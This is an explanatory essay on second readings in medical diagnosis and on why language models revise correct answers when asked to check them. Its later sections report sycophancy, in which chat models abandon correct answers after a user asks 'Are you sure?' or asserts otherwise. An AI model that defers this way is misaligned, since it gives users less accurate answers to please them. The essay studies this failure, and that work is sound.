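Pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope, have more to gain from a second reader because they disagree more often. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) simulated second opinions on breast biopsies by combining pathologists' separate diagnoses and calculating how often the result would have been wrong. The researchers divided 240 biopsies into four sets and distributed these at random among 115 pathologists, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The cases ranged from harmless growths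 through atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not cancer) to invasive cancer.

According to Cutler and Kolter, who discussed the study for the International Menopause Society, single pathologists misclassified 24.7% of cases, and the rate fell to 18% when every case received a second opinion. The additional readers must have corrected considerably more errors than they introduced. Error rates in everyday practice may be quite different, because the researchers selected cases to cover the whole range of diagnoses.

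Second opinions helped whether or not the first pathologist had felt confident. The common practice of asking a colleague only when in doubt therefore misses cases where the pathologist is confident but wrong. Confidence would be a poor basis for deciding which cases to review here, although reviewing every case takes much more of the pathologists' time.

With more than two possible diagnoses, three readers can each choose a different one, leaving no majority. A related simulation, *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, addressed this problem for skin biopsies. When two readers disagreed, the researchers added a third independent reading and used whichever category two of the three had chosen. If all three differed, they used the middle category on a severity scale. This avoids the most extreme answers, but it can settle on a diagnosis that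 only one reader supported.

### Why similar skill matters

Pooled diagnoses are generally more accurate than the *average* doctor's. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) reports that a weighted list of several doctors' independent diagnoses was more accurate than individual doctors' diagnoses, even in groups of two, and that accuracy kept improving up to groups of nine. Groups of nonspecialists also outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. It is harder to tell whether adding colleagues would improve on the work of a hospital's one outstanding diagnostician.

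In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (2016), Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues simulated groups using breast and skin cancer diagnoses made by more than 140 doctors, and compared each group with its best member. Each group adopted either the majority's diagnosis or that of its most confident member. Under both rules, groups tended to beat their best member when the doctors were about equally accurate, and to do worse than that member when their accuracy differed too much. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's account of the research, *Diagnoses*, therefore recommends considering accuracy when choosing doctors to work together, including for double reading of mammograms.

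Letting two colleagues overrule the best doctor when they both disagree improves a yes-or-no diagnosis only if the colleagues are accurate enough. Suppose the best doctor is right 90% of the time and everyone's errors are independent. If each colleague is right 80% of the time, they will correct 64% of the best doctor's mistakes (0.8 × 0.8) and overturn 4% of the correct diagnoses (0.2 × 0.2). At those rates, the group does better than any doctor whose accuracy is below 94%, so it improves on the best doctor's 90%, reaching 92.8%. If each colleague is right only 65% of the time, they correct 42% of the mistakes and overturn 12% of the correct diagnoses. The threshold then drops to about 78%, and the group is right 83.2% of the time, almost seven points less than the best doctor.

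A study of spinal imaging, *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, found the same pattern in both X-rays and MRI scans. It concludes that pooling decisions is the better choice when nobody knows how accurate the individual readers are, because the pooled decision is more accurate than the average reader. It adds that if one reader is known to be far more accurate than the rest, relying on that reader may be wiser.

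In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami and colleagues derived an exact threshold for pairs, using a simple visual task instead of medical images. Two people watched two brief displays of striped patches, and each decided which display contained a patch with slightly different contrast. If they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, *s* (a different quantity from the sensitivity of a medical test), by how steeply their choices changed as the contrast difference grew. A person with a higher *s* can reliably detect smaller differences.

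Their model assumes that partners tell each other how confident they are and follow whoever is more confident. Confidence here means the strength of what a person saw, measured against the noise in that person's own vision. Following the more confident partner is equivalent to adding the two signals, with opposite answers counted as opposite signs. The useful parts then add up to *s*₁ + *s*₂, while two equal, independent amounts of noise grow only by a factor of √2. The model therefore predicts:

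*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

A pair should outperform its better member when the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's. If the members' sensitivities are 10 and 8, the pair's is 12.7. If they are 10 and 3, the pair's is only 9.2, so the stronger member would do better alone. In the experiments, as predicted, pairs with similar sensitivities outperformed their better member and pairs with very different ones did worse.

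The loss comes from treating the two people's confidence as equally informative. If the pair could weight each person's evidence by its reliability, their combined sensitivity would be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never lower than the better member's. So a weak second reader need not do harm if the rule gives that reader little enough weight. The 41% threshold applies to this task and this way of reaching agreement, and there is no reason to expect the same number in radiology.

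The model also assumes that confidence tracks accuracy. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, a 2026 paper, describes later experiments by Koriat that included questions where confidence was misleading. Partners still followed the more confident person on these questions, and they did worse together than alone.

### Conditions for a useful second reading

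A second reading is most likely to help when the reader judges independently, is about as skilled as the first, and has information or insight the first lacked. It also needs a sound rule for settling disagreements. Doctors who reconsider their own diagnosis struggle to judge independently because they already know their first answer. Skill varied even among the experienced radiologists in Duijm and colleagues' study, whose individual sensitivity ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%. The two breast specialists among the eight found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader found.

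The same study shows how much the rule matters when a reviewer does notice something new. Two radiographers, the staff who take the images, also read every mammogram and flagged 713 that the radiologists had not referred. Two radiologists then reviewed those images, knowing what the radiographers had seen, and referred 122 of the women, 36 of whom had cancer. That is 2.4 false alarms per cancer, slightly fewer than for the second radiologist.

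The radiologists dismissed the other 591 flags, which spared 563 healthy women further tests but missed 28 of the 64 cancers that only the radiographers had flagged. Referring all 591 women would have caught those 28 cancers, with 20 false alarms for each.

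## Do doctors improve a diagnosis by reconsidering it?

Doctors sometimes improve a diagnosis by reconsidering it. Residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) have diagnosed difficult cases more accurately after going back over the evidence, but medical students doing much the same exercise have often not improved, and some did worse.

Doctors usually form a diagnosis within minutes by matching the patient, largely unconsciously, to diseases they have seen before. Mamede and Schmidt (2017), in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, explain the argument for reconsidering, which is that slower, conscious reasoning can test the first idea, but people tend to accept an explanation that seems good enough unless something forces them to look again.

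### How deliberate reflection works

Deliberate reflection is a written procedure meant to make doctors reconsider a diagnosis. As Mamede and Schmidt describe it in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* (2023), the doctor reads the case and writes down a first diagnosis. The doctor then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings that would be expected if it were right but are missing. Next, the doctor supposes that the first diagnosis is wrong, names an alternative and makes the same three lists for it. After doing this for every plausible alternative, the doctor ranks all the diagnoses, including the first, by likelihood and chooses the top one.

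Their example is a 48-year-old former smoker who has had three sudden attacks of breathlessness and chest tightness during exertion, each of which passed within hours. A fourth-year medical student considered three diagnoses, with these among the findings listed:

| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but missing | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Wheezing; attacks follow exercise and then clear up | Began in middle age; no history of allergy | Prolonged breathing out | 1 |
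| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | Breathlessness; chest tightness | Normal breathing rate; clear X-ray | Coughing up blood; a risk factor such as immobility | 2 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Many years of smoking | Symptoms come and go | Persistent cough; sputum | 3 |

### Gains among residents

In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (2008), Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte had 42 internal medicine residents in Brazil diagnose 16 written cases, some by pattern recognition and some by reflection. Reflection made no significant difference over all the cases combined, but it improved accuracy on the complex cases and did not change it on the simple ones. Mamede and Schmidt's 2017 review reports gains on complex cases of close to 40% or more in two trials of this kind. These seem to be relative gains, so a 40% gain would raise accuracy from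 30% to 42%, for example.

*Conscious thought beats deliberation without attention in diagnostic decision-making* (Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues, 2010) reports that conscious thought helped doctors, but not students, with complex problems. Mamede and Schmidt's 2023 article, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that residents' accuracy on complex cases rose by more than 35%, while students did worse on those cases after reflecting than when they answered intuitively.

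An analysis of the residents' mistakes suggests that reflection helped them correct errors caused by distracting findings. Mamede, Splinter and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features*, looked for errors set off by a striking finding unrelated to the patient's actual problem. Out of four cases, residents scored an average of 1.71 when answering quickly and 2.09 when reflecting. Errors due to distracting findings fell from 0.85 to 0.47, a drop as large as the whole gain in accuracy. The 50 students did not benefit from reflection, perhaps because they didn't know enough to tell which findings mattered.

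In two further experiments, researchers misled residents on purpose. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010), 36 residents saw a set of cases and then diagnosed new ones, some of which looked similar but had a different diagnosis. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alikes and 2.19 on the other new cases. Reflecting on the look-alikes raised their score to 2.03. The look-alikes had not misled first-year residents, but reflection improved their score too, from 2.03 to 2.31. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues, 2014), 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about a disease. Six hours later they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases resembling that disease, against 0.70 on comparable cases. Mamede and Schmidt report that reflection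 again made up the loss.

These two experiments show that reflection can correct an error the researchers induced, but they probably overstate its value in ordinary practice. The residents reconsidered only the cases in which the researchers had tried to mislead them, so there were unusually many wrong answers to fix. Nobody measured how many correct diagnoses the residents would have abandoned if they had reconsidered the other cases.

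Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020), in *Think Twice*, tried a shorter exercise on 167 physicians who had just sat the Swiss board exam in internal medicine. The physicians diagnosed eight difficult cases, returned to each one for about two minutes, and diagnosed it again. Their average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26 out of 1. The gain was statistically significant, but it was easier to achieve because the physicians started with about three and a half wrong answers for every right one.

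### Better diagnoses, same overconfidence

Careful reflection can improve diagnosis even in dermatology, where one might expect it to help less because doctors rely heavily on recognizing what a lesion looks like. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) showed 12 pictures of skin lesions to 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students had 30 seconds to diagnose each picture. For the next three and a half minutes, 33 of them reflected on the picture, while the other 28 searched for medical terms in a word puzzle. Then everyone gave a final diagnosis. The students who reflected got 49.7% right and the others 38.4%, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions.

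About half of that difference existed before anyone reflected. The reflection group started at 46.0% accuracy and the puzzle group at 40.5%, a gap that was not statistically significant but still inflates the final comparison. The researchers had assigned whole clinical rotations to each group instead of randomizing individual students. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points in the reflection group and fell by 2.1 points in the puzzle group. The difference between those changes, about 0.64 standard deviations, is a fairer estimate of the effect.

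Reflection did not significantly improve calibration, the match between how confident students were and how often they were right. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 15 percentage points in the reflection group and 20 in the puzzle group. On the harder half of the pictures, both groups were overconfident by about 36 points. Students apparently improved some of their answers without getting much better at judging which ones were right.

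### Students who talked themselves out of the right answer

*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) reports how often students changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one and a right diagnosis to a wrong one. The researchers randomly divided 186 fourth- and fifth-year students into three groups and gave them four written cases, whose correct diagnoses included appendicitis and colon cancer. A control group wrote down only a first impression. The other two groups went through guided reflection, in which one group was asked for two alternative diagnoses and the other for six, although students asked for six came up with only three on average.

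Neither version helped. The control group was right 47% of the time. Accuracy fell from 49% to 42% among students who considered two alternatives, and from 45% to 41% among those asked for six. The three groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

The students kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. Of the 70 changes, 30 were from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. Lambe and colleagues treat the two kinds as equally likely, which is reasonable, since chance could easily produce a split of that size. (The changes don't account for the whole fall in accuracy. The group asked for six alternatives made 14 changes in each direction and still lost four points, possibly because some students ran out of time and left the final diagnosis blank.)

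Many students thought of the right diagnosis but didn't choose it. In the two reflection groups, the correct diagnosis was on the student's list about 70% of the time but was the final choice only about 42% of the time. The students' main difficulty was evidently recognizing which of their ideas was right, rather than coming up with alternatives.

Lambe and colleagues had also worried that a long list might make students surer of their first idea, because those who struggled to think of a sixth alternative might conclude that there were no good ones. But confidence barely changed in either group.

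### A second look without instructions

Doctors at work rarely fill in tables of findings. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, came closer to ordinary practice by letting 47 Canadian residents decide what to revise. The residents diagnosed 16 cases quickly, then were asked to go through them all again and reconsider the evidence before confirming or changing each diagnosis. They changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses.

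The table compares these residents with Lambe and colleagues' students. The students' rates are estimates calculated from the reported percentages, and the residents' figures count partly correct diagnoses as wrong.

| | Residents, free to revise | Students, guided reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 41% | About 47% |
| Correction rate | 3.7% (16 of 436) | About 14% |
| Damage rate | 1.0% (3 of 309) | About 21% |
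| Break-even accuracy | 79% | About 40% |

Both groups began with fewer than half their diagnoses right, so initial accuracy doesn't explain why one gained and the other didn't. The students corrected a larger share of their errors, but they also abandoned about a fifth of their correct answers. The residents hardly ever abandoned a correct answer, but their accuracy rose by less than two points because they left nearly all their mistakes unchanged.

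The residents chose fairly well which diagnoses to change. They revised 18% of the diagnoses that were completely wrong and only 2% of those that were fully correct. The paper's discussion describes the 18% as errors "revised correctly", but that is the share revised at all, and many of the new diagnoses were wrong too. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the residents' knowledge limited how much they could improve, since those who knew the disease had usually recognized it the first time and the others could not reason their way to it.

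### Why the trials disagree

Expertise is the best-supported explanation, because Mamede and colleagues saw residents and students respond differently to reflection within the same experiment. The table above is weaker evidence, because only the students had to write out alternatives, so the difference in damage rates could be due to the instructions rather than experience. Lambe and colleagues offer another possibility, that students reason analytically from the start, which would leave less for reflection to add. Very few of these trials included senior doctors. *Think Twice* suggests that they may find it harder to rethink a first impression and may need a more thorough procedure.

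Each resident in the 2008 trial diagnosed both simple and complex cases, so the trial isolates the effect of case difficulty, at least for residents. But a case that is simple for a resident may be far too hard for a student. In the dermatology study, the students who reflected did clearly better than the puzzle group on the easier pictures (77% against 60%) but not significantly better on the harder ones (23% against 17%). The researchers don't give separate starting scores for the easier and harder pictures, so some of the gap on the easier ones may have existed before the students reflected. Still, the results fit the view in Mamede and Schmidt's 2017 review that reflection helps most when a doctor's first answer is often wrong but the doctor knows enough to find the right one.

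That review also argues that structured prompts work better than a general request to think again. In one study it covers, doctors reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) improved when they checked their diagnosis against a list of key features, but not when they checked it without the list. In another, a checklist about the disease helped students, but one about their own possible biases did not. Simply telling doctors to slow down has shown little benefit, according to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020).

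*Think Twice* tested the prompts directly and did not confirm this. It randomly assigned physicians to look for evidence for their first diagnosis, evidence against it, both, or nothing in particular. The gains ranged from two to seven points, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. None of the four prompts asked for alternative diagnoses, so the trial didn't test the full procedure, which took five to seven minutes a case in earlier studies. Lambe and colleagues did ask for alternatives, but their students still gained nothing, so structure alone is evidently not enough.

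Two experiments varied whether doctors could go back to the case, and their results differ. In one, described in the 2017 review, residents examined a simulator that reproduces the signs of heart disease, made a diagnosis, and then checked it using a checklist. The check helped only if they could examine the simulator again. In the other, Monteiro and colleagues randomly gave half their residents the full case on the second pass and the other half only the main complaint and a photograph. Those with the full case made more revisions, apparently 38 of the 60, but were no more accurate.

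A likely reason is that repeating an examination can reveal a heart murmur the doctor missed, which is external evidence in the sense used for AI review, while rereading a written case provides only the same information as before. The residents in Monteiro and colleagues' study also spent an average of 17 seconds on each case the second time, compared with 97 seconds the first, so many of those who could reread the case probably didn't read it carefully. The study included only 60 revisions in all, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

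The effect of extra time is harder to separate from the effect of reflection. Doctors who reflect spend longer on a case, and Hartigan and colleagues note that the residents' gains might come from the extra minutes rather than from less bias. In the dermatology study, the comparison group had the same number of minutes but spent them on a puzzle, so the study can't show how the students would have done if they had just looked at the pictures for longer.

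All these trials used written cases, pictures or simulators, with the available information fixed in advance. In a clinic, a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can order another test. The test may supply evidence that rereading the case cannot, but as Lambe and colleagues point out, it also risks false positives and overdiagnosis, which their experiment could not measure.

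## Why do language models change correct answers when asked to check them?

A language model that checks its own answer has no new information, much like a resident rereading a written case. Often it answers the question again, which turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. The request to check can do further damage if the model treats it as a sign that something needs changing.

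### Early gains and their limits

In an early study, *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it using the comments, up to four times. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 points on average. Some of the largest gains came on tasks such as continuing a conversation, where judges picked the better of two replies and there was no correct first answer that a rewrite could make wrong. On grade-school math problems, which do have a correct answer, the gains were between zero and 0.2 points. In 94% of the math cases, ChatGPT commented that everything in its own work looked good.

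Another gain may have come from better instructions. The task was to write a sentence that included up to 30 given concepts, and self-review had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang and colleagues noticed that the review prompts contained fuller instructions than the original request. When they put those fuller instructions in the original request, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-review lowered the score to 75.1.

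Huang and colleagues ran two versions of the self-check. One lowered GPT-4's score from 191 to 183 out of 200. In the other, they used the answer key to decide when to stop. They left correct answers alone and had the model review and retry wrong ones up to twice. GPT-4 then reached 195.

Because the answer key keeps the model from revising correct answers, the damage rate has to be zero, and Reitich points out that the gain must consist of exactly four corrections. The experiment then tests only whether another attempt succeeds after a failure, not whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Earlier studies that reported successful self-correction in reasoning had used answer keys in this way, and the gains disappeared when Huang and colleagues removed the keys.

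The difference was largest on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the answer key and fell to 38.1% without it. Knowing that an answer is wrong rules out one option, so even a guess is more likely to be right. Huang and colleagues suggest that, without the key, asking the model to review its answer pushed it toward other options that also looked relevant to the question.

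### The same kind of check on 29 models

Zhang tested 29 models that anyone can download and found both large gains and large losses from self-checks. A self-check lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. On Corr2Cause, the accuracy of one coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, while that of another, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fell from 81.7% to 40.4%.

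The counts for two Llama models show how a gain can hide more damage than a loss does.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right to wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong to right | 381 | 122 |
| Stayed wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Correction rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Damage rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The two models fixed the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed nearly a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it had only 230 correct answers to begin with, so it still gained a great deal. That starting score is suspiciously low, because the same model scored 81.6% on GSM8K problems in the benchmark from *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Some of its 381 corrections may therefore have fixed badly formatted answers rather than faulty arithmetic.

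### A check as a second attempt

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same two-pass task. Each answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer and decided whether to keep or change that answer. The people were non-expert crowd workers, and the five main models dated from mid-2024 to January 2025.

The people improved on all three of the tasks. In one, they chose which of four explanations best matched a given answer to a math problem, and their average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. None of the models moved by more than 1.4 points in either direction. In another, they read a film review and guessed the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with it. The people's average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00, while every model's error rose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose the most, from 1.59 to 2.06. (The third task, questions about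 the order of events, produced small changes for everyone.)

To measure the effect of seeing the earlier answer, the researchers also had each model answer again without it, and ran both versions ten times. On the math explanations, four of the five models did about as well either way, and Claude did slightly worse when it saw its earlier answer (80.9% with it, 82.9% without). On the film ratings, all five did worse when they saw it. The only significant benefit was Claude's on the questions about order (54.8% with it, 53.0% without), which is in the paper's tables but not mentioned in its text.

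Tao and colleagues conclude that a model revising its work generates a new answer, with the old one as part of the input, rather than looking for an error. They reason that the model produced its first answer from the question alone, so that answer contains no new evidence about the truth. They report no comparison in which people answered from scratch, so the human participants may have improved through practice or closer attention rather than by reviewing what they had written.

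Suppose a check is just another attempt at the same questions, and a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 20. It will get about 90 right the first time. On a second, independent attempt, it will fix about five of its ten errors, but of the ten uncertain questions it had got right, it will now get about five wrong. That gives a correction rate of 50% and a damage rate of 5.6%, with no change in accuracy.

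The same holds for any mixture of questions. If the model has a chance *q* of getting a question right each time, it is as likely to go from wrong to right, (1 − *q*)*q*, as from right to wrong, *q*(1 − *q*). So answering again explains why correct answers change, and it fits the flat results on the math explanations. It can't explain a consistent loss like the one on the film ratings, so something must also be pulling the model away from its first answer.

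For the film ratings, Tao and colleagues propose that a model's second answer drifts toward the answer it typically gives. Models usually made each other's ratings worse when revising them, but they mostly improved people's ratings, which started out less accurate than the models' own. Both results make sense if a model moves any rating toward its typical answer. But part of the loss in accuracy came from the instruction, which told the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. When told to revise only after finding a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some.

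### When the request implies a fault

People usually ask someone to recheck an answer because they doubt it. A model that has learned from human writing may therefore treat the request as a hint that the answer is wrong. In a conversation, that would be partly reasonable. If a model is right 90% of the time and users question its wrong answers five times as often as its right ones, an answer that gets questioned has a 64% chance of being right. That is lower than 90%, but the answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. If a system automatically sends the same question after every answer, the question gives no information about whether the answer is right, and the model should not treat it as a hint.

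Zhang tested this explanation by giving 11 models five instructions for reviewing the same BoolQ answers. Two urged the model to keep its answer, two urged it to switch, and one was neutral. Average accuracy fell with all five, and least with the neutral one. Stronger pressure to switch increased harmful changes more than helpful ones. This supports the idea that suggesting an error does damage, but it can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when the instructions urged the model to keep its answer.

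No wording of the request to check an answer has proved safe for every task. Huang and colleagues tried three on Llama-2, an open model from 2023 that scored 62% on arithmetic and 64% on CommonSenseQA before it was asked to check. "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation" lowered accuracy the least of the three on arithmetic, to 58%, but the most on CommonSenseQA, to 24%.

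A challenge from a user puts more pressure on a model to change its answer than an instruction to review does. In Saadat and Nemzer's test, GPT-5.2's score fell by a net 33 percentage points when it was asked "Are you sure?" Tao and colleagues tested the same model on the math explanations. They told it that the earlier answer came from another annotator and that it didn't have to agree, and its score fell by only about one point. The tasks also differed, so the wording may not account for the whole gap, but simply answering again should not lower a model's score by 33 points.

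One possible cause is that chat models give extra weight to what users say. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Pan and colleagues showing that most models trained to follow instructions favor a user's assertion over their own when the two conflict, and relates this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. "Are you sure?" makes no claim, but a model with this tendency could easily treat it as disagreement. Not every model shows the effect, since the same question left Claude Sonnet 4.5's score almost unchanged.

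### Finding an error and fixing it

A model may detect that an answer is wrong without being able to produce the right one. Tao and colleagues found that on the math explanations, models changed their wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as their correct ones. So the models had some ability to detect errors, but their accuracy didn't improve.

Checking can lower a model's accuracy even if the model is much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Suppose it has 80 of 100 answers right, and changes 5% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It then makes four right answers wrong and changes six wrong answers, some of which may still be wrong after the change. If only two of those six become right, the model's score falls from 80 to 78.

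To separate finding errors from fixing them, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its answer was correct, without revealing the right one. The models then kept at least 97% of their correct answers. When told that an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% of its errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%. GPT-4o fixed 33%, the rate expected from guessing at random among the three remaining options. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B fixed only 17%. Tao and colleagues suggest that telling a model only that its answer is wrong often isn't enough to change an answer it was confident in.

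Li found an even weaker connection between detecting errors and fixing them. GPT-3.5 identified 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 27% when asked to correct its work. Claude 3 Haiku identified 10% and fixed 29%. Li used separate prompts for the two tests, so a model could fix an error it had not recognized by solving the problem again. The results table shows that hints about the error's location hurt two of the three models, although the abstract reports that they hurt all three. The third, DeepSeek, fixed eight errors with the hints and five without.

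DeepSeek, the strongest model, had a low correction rate, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. Only 22% of its errors were slips in calculation, against 62% of GPT-3.5's, which is evidence that DeepSeek's errors were deeper. But DeepSeek made so few errors that the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models.

Still, we would expect something like the paradox if revision is a second attempt. A weak model makes many errors on problems it could easily have got right, and another try will often fix them. A strong model's few remaining errors are more likely to be on problems it gets wrong nearly every time. This would explain why a strong model makes so few corrections to offset the damage from review, but not why review does damage.

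### Errors in a model's own text

Some experiments suggest that models overlook errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same mistake into either the user's message or the model's own reply, then let the model continue. For example, a model corrected a user's claim that 1 + 1 is 3, but stopped without correcting the same claim when it appeared as the model's own answer.

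Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot, and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's text but only 28 in its own, its blind spot is 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models, none of which had special training to reason at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

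The models evidently knew enough to correct the mistakes, since they corrected them when the mistakes came from the user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which seldom show anyone noticing and correcting a mistake. In several widely used collections, the typical response contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical response contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

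Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea using the labels that mark each passage of a chat model's input as coming from the user, the model, a software tool or the system's memory. They took a wrong claim in the model's own reasoning and repeated it word for word under one of the other labels. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels made the model significantly more likely to point out the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On math problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 87% of the time when it also appeared as a stored memory.

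Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning made little difference, so labeling it as a memory mattered more than repeating it. General warnings that earlier steps might be wrong didn't work well either. With the best of three such warnings, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim in 23% of cases, compared with 70% when the claim was labeled as a memory.

These effects are large, but they are limited evidence about ordinary self-checks. Chen and colleagues used only problems on which the model had failed to correct itself unprompted, and they counted only explicit rejections of the mistake. Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake, so relabeling made little difference to accuracy. Tsui used mostly artificial errors. When Tsui presented models' own natural errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

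Both experiments also start with an error, so they can show why a model fails to correct wrong answers but not why it changes correct ones. A model might well be more likely to reject a correct answer when it is presented as someone else's. In their instructions, Tao and colleagues described every earlier answer as another annotator's, even when the model had written it, and accuracy on the math explanations still didn't rise.

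### Where self-checks help

A second pass can help even without new information if checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The logic puzzles that Stav and colleagues used require choosing true or false for each variable so that a formula holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires putting in the values. After a self-check, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. These gains are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Tao and colleagues' argument. A model can get more out of the question by doing more work on it, even if its first answer contains no new evidence.

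Stav and colleagues also had two AI models rate how easy it is to verify answers to each type of problem in BBEH. Self-checks tended to help more on problems rated easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Recommending films, where there is little to verify, was among the tasks where self-checks didn't help or made results worse. In Codenames, a word game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

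Tie and colleagues report broader success. They tested 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets covering knowledge, math and coding, and most of the methods raised average accuracy. In Chain-of-Verification, a model writes questions to test its own answer and then answers them. Using this method on three difficult datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 40.8% of its errors and changed 7.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

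Nearly all the benefit implied by those rates comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the expected gain is about 19 points. The expected gain is only about 0.2 points each on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and AQUA, which tests math, because initial accuracy on both was almost exactly at break-even. But models in the study averaged only 18.6% on GPQA before any correction, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, since its questions normally have four options. A score that low suggests a problem with the first prompt or the scoring, which the second pass may have fixed.

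Part of the benefit may also come from doing more work, not from reviewing it. On GSM8K, models averaged 92.0% when asked to work step by step from the start and 91.7% with Self-Refine, the method of Madaan and colleagues. But on harder math problems, working step by step lowered the average by 2.5 points, while Self-Refine raised it by 6.7.

Combining revision with a vote is a more promising approach. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight separate solutions to each math problem. They put each solution through four rounds of criticism and rewriting, then took the most common answer. They tested four small open models on five sets of problems, and in 18 of the 20 comparisons this method beat a vote among eight unrevised solutions. On one set of 500 problems, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.2% with revision and 49.8% without it. The vote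 limits the harm from a bad revision, because one spoiled solution rarely changes the most common answer.

The two methods started with equal numbers of solutions, but the revisions required about 13 times as many calls to the model, and extra calls can help without any criticism. When Huang and colleagues let copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers, accuracy reached 83.0% after nine responses, while a simple vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Bilal and colleagues tested two models with rewriting but no criticism, and for both, rewriting alone produced most of the gain on those 500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for instance, scored 79.0% with a plain vote, 80.4% with rewriting alone and 81.6% with rewriting and criticism.

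### Training a model to check itself

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to check its own work by rewarding successful outputs during training. Bilal and colleagues describe one such method, SCoRe, which trains a model over successive attempts at the same problem. If the reward depends on the final answer, the model gets less reward when it changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The answer key that Huang and colleagues objected to is legitimate here because the model needs it only during training.

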